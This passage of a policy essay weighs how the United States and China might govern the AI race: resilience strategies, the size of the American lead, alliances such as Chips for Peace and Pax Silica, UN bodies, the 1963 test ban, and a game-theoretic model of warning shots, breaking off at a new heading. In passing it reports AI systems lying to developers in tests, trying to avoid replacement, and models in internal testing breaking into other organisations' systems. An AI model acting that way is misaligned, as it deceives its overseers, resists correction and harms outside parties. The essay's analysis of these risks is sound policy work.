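MAIM and Bessent's warning both rest on the premise that the loser of the race would be helpless. James Fearon, a political scientist who also wrote for the collection, disputes this, arguing that even AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike or build a perfect defence against them. The defender can use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and keep systems off networks, and the attacker can't rehearse the operation under real conditions. The leading country could grow far richer and stronger in conventional arms and still not dare to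 invade. If Fearon is right, losing the race would be damaging but survivable, and neither country would have much reason to sabotage the other. He worries more that AGI will help small groups build weapons of mass destruction.

But Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Sarah Kreps, writing alongside him, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed is the problem, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, and rivals who expect sabotage have strong reason to hide what they are doing.

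The threat of sabotage makes it difficult to rely on a lead and on deterrence together. The further ahead the United States gets, the more reason China has to attack American projects. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, predicts that rivals would prevent a lead large enough to feel safe in Washington.

### Preparing to ride it out

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, begins with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI development. Washington could make this its own doctrine without waiting for a treaty. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI progress and AI accidents abroad, and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into dispersing and protecting data centres, strengthening cybersecurity, and preparing power grids and other essential services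 to run while damaged. An attacker would then gain little from a first strike and would still face retaliation.

Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also starts from what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry hard to knock out and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that US leaders still have choices whatever course AGI takes. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it. Mazarr puts more weight on reassuring China.

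These defensive measures could also help a country compete. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) explored scenarios in which AI accidents are a normal consequence of using the technology, and found that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive one. Like the safety measures that a country can take alone, most of these measures are worth having even if China does nothing.

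Whether resilience would be enough depends on how suddenly AI advances. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, because laboratories must still validate discoveries and factories must still make things. He reports that Chinese experts also see a long contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. But Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, which he attributes partly to AI systems helping to build their successors. If that continues, there will be much less time to protect hospitals and power grids. Resilience also does nothing to prevent a system from escaping control in another country, though it limits the damage.

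### How large the lead is

Most estimates of the American lead are in months. In April 2026 Bessent put it at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts it at six to seven months in its analysis *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* The two figures probably rest on different measures, so the difference may not mean that the lead has grown. The Korea Times notes that the best Chinese models match American ones on some measures.

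The gap in computing power looks bigger. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute. Anthropic argues in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that the democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial as well as a political interest in that conclusion.

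China keeps up with fewer chips partly because its developers can learn from American companies which methods work, and can train their own models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. In September, American security agencies alleged that Chinese companies had used distillation to extract billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process. ChinaTalk estimates that without such help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

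### What the lead would buy

Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on safety (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). As a rough calculation, if the present American lead is six and a half months, and American developers drop to half speed while Chinese developers carry on as before, China would draw level after 13 months. The Americans would have made six and a half months' worth of progress in that time, so they would have gained six and a half months for safety, the same as the length of the lead. Slowing down more gently would spread the gain over a longer period without increasing it.

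The United States gains more time if Chinese developers also slow down because they have less to copy. If they worked at three quarters of their usual speed, the lead would last 26 months and yield 13 extra months, near the bottom of Amodei's range. These speeds are only illustrative. In both cases, the United States ends up level with China, which Bessent would never accept, so the time it could use is shorter.

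ChinaTalk is more optimistic about what the United States could do alone. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so a developer that gives up compute loses less ground than one might expect. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, a developer with a tenfold advantage that gave up half its compute would lose about 30 percent of its lead. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting compute or automated AI research would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Holding finished models back for testing would reduce the lead even less, because Chinese developers would have to wait for new models to learn from. Many safety measures would take up less still, and Astral Codex Ten puts the cost of safety advocates' concrete demands at perhaps 1 or 2 percent.

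These estimates weaken the claims that the United States can't risk being cautious unless China agrees to caution, and that it needs a treaty before it can start being cautious.

### Whether anyone has spent it on caution

The American government has given up a little of its lead. The Center for American Progress describes a secret licensing system, in effect compulsory, that the administration built in mid-2026. Officials used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, but they exempted Chinese open models. An administration thinking only of the race would be unlikely to have delayed its own country's best models while letting Chinese ones through.

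A delayed release protects the public from a model's misuse but doesn't slow the work inside the company. In the summer's most alarming incidents, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were still testing internally broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies paused training on new models and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Bessent's claim that "we can't pause" is too sweeping, since American companies did pause without any Chinese promise, and McGuire still judged the United States to be ahead after the September summit. But the companies paused only long enough to make those fixes, whereas Amodei now wants the extra year or two so that the wider science of controlling AI can catch up.

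They stopped there partly because no single company holds the national lead. Anthropic's closest competitor is OpenAI, so a company that waits six months may stay ahead of China and still lose its customers to another American firm. After the summer's incidents Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, but he says some of this is legally difficult and would need government support. In September Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy". By November Amodei was proposing principles for legislation, which could hold all the American companies to the same pace (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

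## The case for an alliance first and the case for including every state

A law that slowed every American developer would not slow Chinese developers, and the United States depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands to make the most advanced chips. Some analysts would therefore start with allies that trust one another, who would pool their chips, agree on safety rules and then offer their rivals terms for joining. Others would invite every state from the start, because an AI-designed pathogen or a runaway system would threaten countries both inside and outside an alliance.

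### Three plans for an alliance

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped the coalition would grow until its remaining adversaries were so isolated that they would be better off accepting the same offer. For China, accepting would mean giving up the contest with the democracies in return for a share of the benefits.

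O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, went further into how such a club might run. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, took the name from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech on sharing peaceful nuclear technology. The United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe would form the core, and most other states could join if they accepted three commitments:

- Safety regulation: each member makes its own developers meet common standards aimed at global catastrophes. Governments watch the biggest users of cloud computing to find out who is building frontier models. Models without dangerous abilities stay outside the system.
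- Benefit-sharing: the countries that gain most from AI help the others, for example with cheap access to models, computing capacity or cash.
- Nonproliferation: members stop outsiders from obtaining high-risk models, through export controls, tighter security at AI companies and perhaps mechanisms built into the chips themselves.

The commitments support one another. Benefit-sharing compensates poorer members for the cost of regulation, and nonproliferation stops countries outside the club from undercutting its members. Under O'Keefe's proposal, a central organisation would write the standards and each government would enforce them at home. Inspectors from the organisation and reviewers from other member states would check the results. A government that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

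Expulsion is a serious threat because the United States and its democratic partners account for more than 90 percent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, according to O'Keefe. Feith (2026) similarly told the US Senate's banking committee that computing power is likely to decide the contest with China, and that American and allied export controls are a large part of why Chinese chips are falling further behind.

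O'Keefe admits that the plan works best if private companies build frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that runs its own AI project, or depends on a national champion for its security, would have to police itself. Under benefit-sharing, a state could also collect chips and models and then leave. The chips that train a dangerous model also run hospitals' software, while weapons-grade uranium has few other uses, so cutting a country off from chips would do far more harm to ordinary people than denying it that uranium.

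O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join the club, but gives a practical reason to include it. If China builds its own supply of advanced chips, a club that excludes it would lose much of its power to enforce its rules. China would get access to chips and membership in return for regulating its developers to the common standard, which is much less than the entente would require of it.

Pax Silica is the only one of these plans that any government has put into practice. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, launched it in December 2025, and its early members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and the United Kingdom. India joined in February 2026. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) celebrates Israel and Qatar joining the American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January. Qatar is not a democracy, so the members share supply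 chains more than political values.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes Pax Silica as a way to shore up the supply chain for American AI data centres. Pax Silica sets no safety rules for frontier models and has made no public offer to China. Its members get a more secure place in an industry led by the United States. This fits the change Werbach noticed in Washington, where officials now define "American AI" by whose chips and models it uses, whereas the Biden administration expected partners to make substantive commitments. The Biden administration also tried to sort all countries by trust, using a chip export rule, since rescinded, that put close allies, embargoed states and everyone else in separate groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

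Pax Silica could one day supply the members and leverage for something like Chips for Peace, but at present it deals with exports and not safety.

### How "We Must Pace the Frontier" revises the entente

Amodei's view of the democracies' lead in AI has changed more than his view of China. In 2024 he wanted the democracies to build quickly and win. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he argued that an even race was the most dangerous kind. If neither country was ahead, it would be rational for both to keep pushing because the technology had so much economic and military value, and only very strong evidence of danger would stop them. By January 2026 he was describing limits on chip sales as a way to give democracies a "buffer" in which to build more carefully, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026).

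"We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei's essay of September 2026, proposes using that buffer. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and a common pace. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Amodei adds that the steps need not come strictly in that order.

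The last step has four levels, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. The highest is a full pause, but Amodei thinks an agreement to pause is unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

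The entente is still the middle part of Amodei's plan. He still wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", supports chip controls and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he now asks the coalition to slow down, and he would approach China before the coalition has won. In his November essay, he recommended coordinating with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomed the warning line that Trump and Xi had announced.

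Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reads the September essay as saying that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. A bigger lead would therefore let them be more cautious, but the measures that enlarge the lead are also the ones that Beijing most resents.

### Whether a bloc makes China race harder

Beijing's reaction suggests that it does. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times accusing Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Global Times is a state newspaper, and it would probably have objected to any plan that kept the chip controls. The response of Chinese engineers is stronger evidence because they had less reason to posture.

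ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his specialised work within a year, and mourns the prospect. He keeps working on it partly because rival companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He also fears a future in which Anthropic alone controls the most advanced AI, which he compares to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Most comments on the post were supportive. ChinaTalk concludes that the Chinese who know the American AI community best are starting to see only hostility to China in its motives.

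Liu's post is stronger evidence that he fears an American monopoly than that such fear speeds up AI development, because he was already at DeepSeek and says competition between companies would have kept him there. But he gives that fear as a reason for choosing DeepSeek and staying, and a government might reason the same way. Bauschard thinks an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

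Hostile language may also reduce domestic support for cooperation. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter in The Straits Times from a freelance policy adviser, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to working with it against a common threat. The adviser concedes that the study did not cover political leaders, who would decide whether to cooperate.

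A formal model supports part of the objection. The New Indian Express column describes a preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The researchers modelled a race between a leader and a follower, and varied four things:

- how far ahead the leader is
- how much the winner gains
- how much a loss of control would cost
- how sure the players are that there is a prize at all

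Depending on these values, both pause, both race, or both want to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In the remaining case, which the researchers call Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The columnist thinks Amodei's essay assumes this case. In the model, the follower stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as more costly, but not if its chips are cut off.

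This is a fair criticism of chip controls as a way to change China's mind, but it does not show that they are useless. A country that is behind will develop AI more slowly with fewer chips, even if it is just as determined to race, and Amodei may expect no more than that from the controls.

Defenders of an alliance reply that governments make concessions when they have something to lose. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that a longer American lead would allow more time to manage risks and increase American leverage in international negotiations. They also recommend diplomacy to keep cooperation possible. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein accept that China will never agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They propose that Washington threaten to throttle trade to bring Beijing into a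 deal that binds both countries.

As a rough calculation, suppose that catching up would be worth ten times as much to China as the terms a bloc offers. China then does better to accept only if it thinks its chance of catching up is below one in ten. Chip controls lower that chance, and a better offer raises the threshold. If the bloc doubled the value of its offer, the threshold would be one in five. If the bloc imposes controls without making an offer, China has nothing to accept, however low its chance of catching up.

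By that test the reply is sound in principle, but Pax Silica fails the test and Amodei's plan only partly meets it. Amodei would let China benefit from American restraint but would keep the chip controls whatever China did. O'Keefe's club and the deal Goldstein and Salib want both offer Beijing something in return for changing its behaviour. The offer loses value as China learns to make advanced chips itself.

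### Why leave nobody out?

The first argument for including every state is that a catastrophe would also harm countries outside an agreement. If a group anywhere used AI to make a contagious pathogen, it would spread to countries whether or not they had signed strict rules. Most of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and they would be at risk too.

States left outside could also become havens. O'Keefe warns that governments may loosen their laws to attract capital and talent from stricter countries. The risk depends on what a developer wants to do there. Training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, and few places have one. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent, the European Union about 5 percent and everyone else around 5 percent.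 A haven for training would therefore be easy to spot and would depend on imported chips. Running an already trained model takes far less computing power, and anyone can copy an open model, so a haven for misusing existing models would need very little. The United States and China could not close such a haven on their own.

The Korea Times points out that many middle powers want a say in the standards that will shape their societies but lack the computing power to build rival models. It suggests that they pool their resources. Without a say, they may ignore the rules. McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, argues in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that developing countries that rely on Chinese goods and investment will not divide into two economic blocs. If Chinese companies sell cheaper AI models, these countries will buy them, particularly if Washington offers no alternative.

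McFaul's argument counts against an alliance as well as against a two-power deal. O'Keefe's answer is a benefit-sharing programme that the recipients help design from the start. But O'Keefe reports that some people in poorer countries think similar programmes under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, fell short of their promises.

### What the United Nations and China have set up

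The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. Like the reports of the panel that assesses climate science, these are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss the findings and compare their approaches. The General Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

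Neither body can inspect a laboratory or bind a government, and their mandate excludes military AI. Despite these limits, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members when the General Assembly considered them in February 2026. Only Paraguay joined it, and 117 countries voted in favour. The panel may still help Washington and Beijing, since a shared account of the evidence would give their officials common definitions to argue from. But the United States can easily dismiss the findings of a panel it voted against.

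China has proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in July 2025 in Shanghai, its likely headquarters, and Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. Beijing presents the organisation as a way to share AI with poorer countries and to align rules and technical standards. It has not proposed that the organisation carry out inspections or limit frontier models, so even if many states join, the organisation would do little by itself about loss of control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called again for shared governance rules and technical standards at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026.

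An organisation based in Shanghai would struggle to serve as a meeting place for rivals, because many American officials would see it as China's counterpart to Pax Silica and equally one-sided. China can reply that the organisation, unlike Pax Silica, invites every state.

Werbach expected China to gain influence in international organisations as the United States withdrew, but also expected those organisations to lose influence. China might then have more say over rules that do not cover most of the world's frontier AI.

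### Proposals for a treaty or an agency

Campaigners want much more than a panel and a dialogue. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and others signed a Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that no country would allow. With less than a month left, no such agreement is close. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to be fatal to humanity, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts some research, but neither government has pursued the proposal.

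The Korea Times article proposes a slower route that starts with voluntary pledges, moves to independent evaluation, and ends with binding rules and an international enforcement body. O'Keefe doubts that states would let any international body regulate their AI industries directly, so Chips for Peace leaves enforcement to national governments.

Another obstacle to a treaty is that the U.S. Senate would have to ratify it, which is why Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, calls it a "non-starter" in Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. The Asia Society briefing also expects something looser than a treaty over at least one to two years, with layers of technical contacts, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, starting with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology.

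One treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, which the United States signed under Biden. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not cover national defence, where governments most fear one another.

### Breadth against depth

Agreements that include more governments tend to require less of each, as in these examples. In November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in England. They acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate, but accepted no limits. A smaller group can demand more of its members because fewer governments have to agree and each has more to lose if the deal fails.

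Trump made the broad approach even harder in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech to the Asia-Pacific leaders, he rejected "globalist regulation" and anything else that could control or restrain AI, Interfax-Ukraine reported, citing Fox News. He also called the technology almost entirely good, but with some bad elements that needed careful management. According to China's foreign ministry, he called for cooperation on super intelligence when he met Xi.

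These remarks rule out a global regulator while Trump is president but leave room for talks between two governments, though how much is uncertain. If he meant literally that he objects to anything that could control AI, he would also object to limits agreed with Xi alone. But he seems to mind most about foreigners setting rules for American companies, and he could more easily defend a bilateral deal that he negotiated himself.

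Xi wants both a bilateral agreement and an inclusive one, so the two leaders' positions overlap only on the bilateral one. For supporters of an inclusive agreement, the practical hope is that a small agreement between Washington and Beijing could grow to include other states.

### Widening a small agreement

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the best precedent for negotiating in a small group. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tried for years to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, and from 1962 they did so in a committee of eighteen nations. They could not agree on how to check for underground explosions. In July 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, negotiators from the three countries met alone in Moscow and finished a treaty in under two weeks.

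The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a nuclear test ban in 1963 by limiting it to tests that other countries could detect from a distance. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The three countries signed it on 5 August and opened it to every state three days later. More than a hundred had signed within months. Each of the three could veto any amendment.

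So a small group can grow quickly, at least if joining requires little of the newcomers. Nearly every state joined the treaty, but most of those that signed had no nuclear weapons to test. France and China, the two holdouts whose membership would have mattered most, had nuclear programmes and refused to sign. China denounced the treaty as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. It exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

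An AI agreement between the United States and China would start from a stronger position, because the two countries hold about 90 percent of computing capacity and no third country is close to the frontier. It could also start with a rule that other countries would find easy to accept, such as a common ban on helping anyone build biological weapons, since most governments would give up nothing by agreeing to it. A limit on training would be harder to extend because it would restrict the countries that hope to catch up. They would object, as China did to the nuclear test ban treaty in 1963, that the limit protects the countries already ahead.

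The test ban is also a reason not to assume that a narrow agreement will deepen. The superpowers moved their tests underground and continued them for decades. The New Indian Express column points out that nobody can yet measure from outside an AI laboratory how fast its systems are improving themselves. A treaty that covers only what outsiders can see might leave out the most dangerous work.

Some current proposals already include plans to bring in other states later. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, a September post in the China newsletter Sinocism that Bill drafted with an AI model, suggests quarterly talks in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland. Norms that worked between the two governments would later become multilateral. The Asia Society briefing also expresses hope that the bilateral dialogue could eventually become the foundation of a global organisation. Inviting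 other states early would help with legitimacy. They could send observers or comment on drafts without gaining a veto, an opportunity the other signatories of the 1963 treaty never had.

### The four arrangements compared

The compute shares below come from the Korea Times figures, which cover all AI computing capacity, not just what is used to train frontier models. An alliance of the United States and the European Union would have about 80 percent, or about 85 percent if every other country except China joined. That is less than a bilateral deal between the United States and China would cover today. But an alliance would include most of the factories that make new chips, so it would have more control over who gets computing power in future. The other entries are judgements based on the arguments above.

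| | United States alone | United States and China | Alliance first | Every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fastest, since it needs only domestic decisions | Months for a warning line, probably years for limits | Months for supply-chain deals, longer for common safety rules | Years for anything binding |
| Share of compute | About 75% | About 90% | About 80–85% | Nearly all |
| Ease of checking | Easiest, with evaluators inside companies | Hard, because the rivals guard their secrets, though there are few sites to watch | Fairly easy among members, no better than now for China | Hardest, with many states and uneven expertise |
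| Incentive to defect | Strong pressure to drop the rules if China gains ground | High for limits on capability, low for warnings and bioweapons | Low for members that need American chips, but outsiders may race | High for states that can profit from lax rules |
| Legitimacy | Low abroad | Low among states with no say | Moderate among members, very low in Beijing | Highest |

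## Why a dangerous incident might or might not make agreement easier

All these arrangements require governments to give up something they have so far kept, whether secrecy, chips or speed. Many people who work on AI risk doubt that argument alone will persuade governments to do this and think it will take a frightening event. They call such an event a warning shot, meaning an AI incident that causes or nearly causes harm, stops short of irreversible catastrophe, and could alert governments to a larger danger. An AI agent might black out a region, for example, or there might be a near miss, an event that could have caused a disaster but did not.

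Some people think a dangerous incident would create political will that argument can't. Others expect governments to dismiss it, misread it or treat it as a reason to race. Still others think it would help only those who had already prepared a response.

### Why an event might succeed where argument fails

An official can read many reports about losing control of AI and still consider the risk less urgent than next month's trade talks. If investigators traced a blackout to an AI system, officials would find it harder to put off dealing with the risk, because voters would have lost electricity.

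Everyone also learns of a major disaster at about the same time. A minister who privately worries about AI may say nothing for fear of looking foolish. After a widely reported disaster, the minister knows that colleagues share the worry and that officials in the rival capital have seen the same news. This shared knowledge matters a great deal if each government will restrict its AI development only when it expects the other to do the same. The interview in which Jeremie Harris called a treaty a "non-starter" has a title that expresses the hope that a disaster would prompt both governments to act: *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*.

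There is also some reason to expect a warning before it is too late. If many AI systems are in use and some are badly flawed, a reckless one will probably misbehave before a highly capable one does. Suppose that each of 100 flawed systems has a 3 percent chance of trying something dangerous and failing in public. If the systems behave independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 95 percent. But companies build many products on the same few models, so those products share faults, which lowers the chance. The argument also fails if capabilities jump so quickly that there is no long period when systems are clumsy enough to fail.

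### Why governments might waste the warning

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the treaty of November 2025. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he used COVID-19 to test the hope that a disaster would prompt governments to act. In early 2021, he had advised colleagues to treat the pandemic as a rehearsal for AI. He thought an obvious reform was a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or lethal in order to study them. No ban followed, although millions of people had just died and, by his account, only a handful of researchers had much interest in continuing the work. Soares reasoned that AI would be harder to restrict, because enormous commercial interests favour rushing ahead and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.

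Soares's readers reasonably objected that COVID is only one case, and that a government can fail at one task while managing a harder one. One reader listed strong American responses to other threats, including the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Y2K computer bug, asteroids and loosely guarded Soviet nuclear weapons. The list is weaker evidence that warning shots help than it seems, because governments fixed the Y2K bug before it caused a disaster. That case shows they can sometimes act on argument alone. Another reader noted that campaigners usually allow six to ten years for a major reform, whereas Soares gave his verdict in the pandemic's third year.

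*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that by August 2025 Washington seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, but there had been little or no coordination between countries. The lack of coordination is the more discouraging part for the prospect of an agreement between rivals.

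Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the warnings to be poor. They argue that a superintelligence would not attack so clumsily that people had time to shut it down. Any disaster that people survive would therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and people could blame it on something other than the race to superintelligence. Developers might use it to argue for going faster. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, developers might say that the real danger was bad people, and that they must hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, developers might say that a smarter model would have noticed.

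After an incident, it may not be clear that AI was involved. Scientists still argue about where COVID came from, and a pathogen designed with AI might carry no trace of AI's role. If a faulty AI harmed patients in several hospitals, the cause could at first look like broken equipment. If the United States and China could not establish whose model caused the harm, each would find it convenient to blame the other's.

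Smaller events may prompt little response because each one is only slightly worse than the last. AI systems have lied to their developers in tests and tried to avoid being replaced. Yudkowsky and Soares call the world's response "a collective shrug". They wrote that before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems and companies paused training, so the description fits less well now.

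Even people who take an incident seriously may be unable to learn much from it. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and could then redesign the spacecraft. AI developers can rarely trace bad behaviour to a faulty part. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, developers retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Without knowing the cause, two governments that wanted to prevent a repeat would find it difficult to agree on what to prohibit.

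### Why preparation might decide the outcome

Yudkowsky and Soares still think a warning shot could be useful to people who were ready for it. They note that after the attacks of 11 September, the United States toppled the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some American officials already wanted to. Politicians who were similarly prepared might use a minor AI disaster to ban the development of superintelligence.

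The political scientist John Kingdon gave a more general account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In his view, major policy changes happen when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal and the politics are favourable at the same time. A disaster mostly helps people recognise the problem, and if nobody has a proposal, people turn to other issues.

Little of this preparation has happened, according to *Preparing for a warning shot*, an exploratory post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post argues that planning for ambiguous incidents is especially neglected. It also argues that an irreversible disaster that comes too quickly for any warning now looks less likely than early writers on AI safety often assumed.

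But supporters of racing can prepare too. Someone who wants a crash military programme or tighter chip controls can have a bill ready to introduce right after an incident. An agreement also requires the two countries' proposals to be compatible. If Washington is ready to demand inspections of Chinese laboratories and Beijing is ready to demand an end to chip controls, they may still agree on nothing.

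### A model of two frightened states

A simple model can show how fear of disaster might change what each government wants to do. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race. Leaving disaster aside, their payoffs are:

- both restrain: 3 each
- one races alone: 5 for the racer and −2 for the other
- both race: 2 each

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a disaster does 20 units of harm to each state. The probability of a disaster is p if both states race, half of p if only one races, and zero if neither does.

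The risk of disaster lowers each side's expected payoff by 20 times the disaster's probability. If only one side races, it can expect 5 − 10p and the other side −2 − 10p. If both race, each can expect 2 − 20p.

If the rival holds back, racing is better when 5 − 10p is greater than 3, which means p is below 0.2. If the rival races, racing is better when 2 − 20p is greater than −2 − 10p, which means p is below 0.4. So when p is below 0.2, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. When p is between 0.2 and 0.4, each does best by copying the other, which makes it an assurance game. When p is above 0.4, each does better by holding back whatever the other does.

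The table gives one state's expected payoff in each situation. In the last row, discussed below, the incident also makes winning look more valuable.

| Estimated risk (p) | Both restrain | It races alone | It restrains alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 4 | −3 | 0 | Race |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | −5 | −4 | Copy the other |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | −7 | −8 | Restrain |
| 0.3, with a bigger prize | 3 | 4 | −7 | −4 | Race |

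In the assurance game, a state's choice depends on q, the probability it assigns to the other state restraining itself. When p is 0.3, restraint yields 3q − 5(1 − q) on average and racing yields 2q − 4(1 − q), so restraint is the better choice if q is above 0.5.

More generally, a state's confidence in its rival, q, has to be above 2 − 5p, where p is its estimate of the risk. At a risk of 0.25 it needs to be more than 75 percent confident, but at 0.35 it needs only 25 percent. A state that sees more risk therefore needs less trust, which is the best argument in the model for the value of a warning shot. If an incident raised both states' estimates from 0.1 to 0.3, each could believe a promise of restraint that it could not have believed before. They still might not stop, because if both are already racing at 0.3, each loses by stopping alone.

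### When only one state is frightened

Now suppose that an American system nearly causes a disaster and Washington keeps the details secret. Washington raises its estimate from 0.1 to 0.3, but Beijing's stays at 0.1, so Beijing still does better by racing. Washington knows this. It expects −4 if it races too and −5 if it restrains itself alone, so it races. The incident has lowered Washington's expected outcome from 0 to −4 without changing its behaviour.

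Washington could send Beijing evidence of the incident, but this might reveal what American models can do, and Beijing might suspect a trick to slow China's AI development.

Both states could also be frightened without either knowing that the other is. Suppose each thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other has raised its estimate to 0.3, and an 80 percent chance that a frightened rival would hold back. Each then puts the chance of the other holding back at 48 percent, just short of what it needs to do the same, so both race. A warning line that carried a believable account of the incident could raise that chance enough for both to hold back, without itself imposing any limits.

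### When the incident makes the prize look bigger

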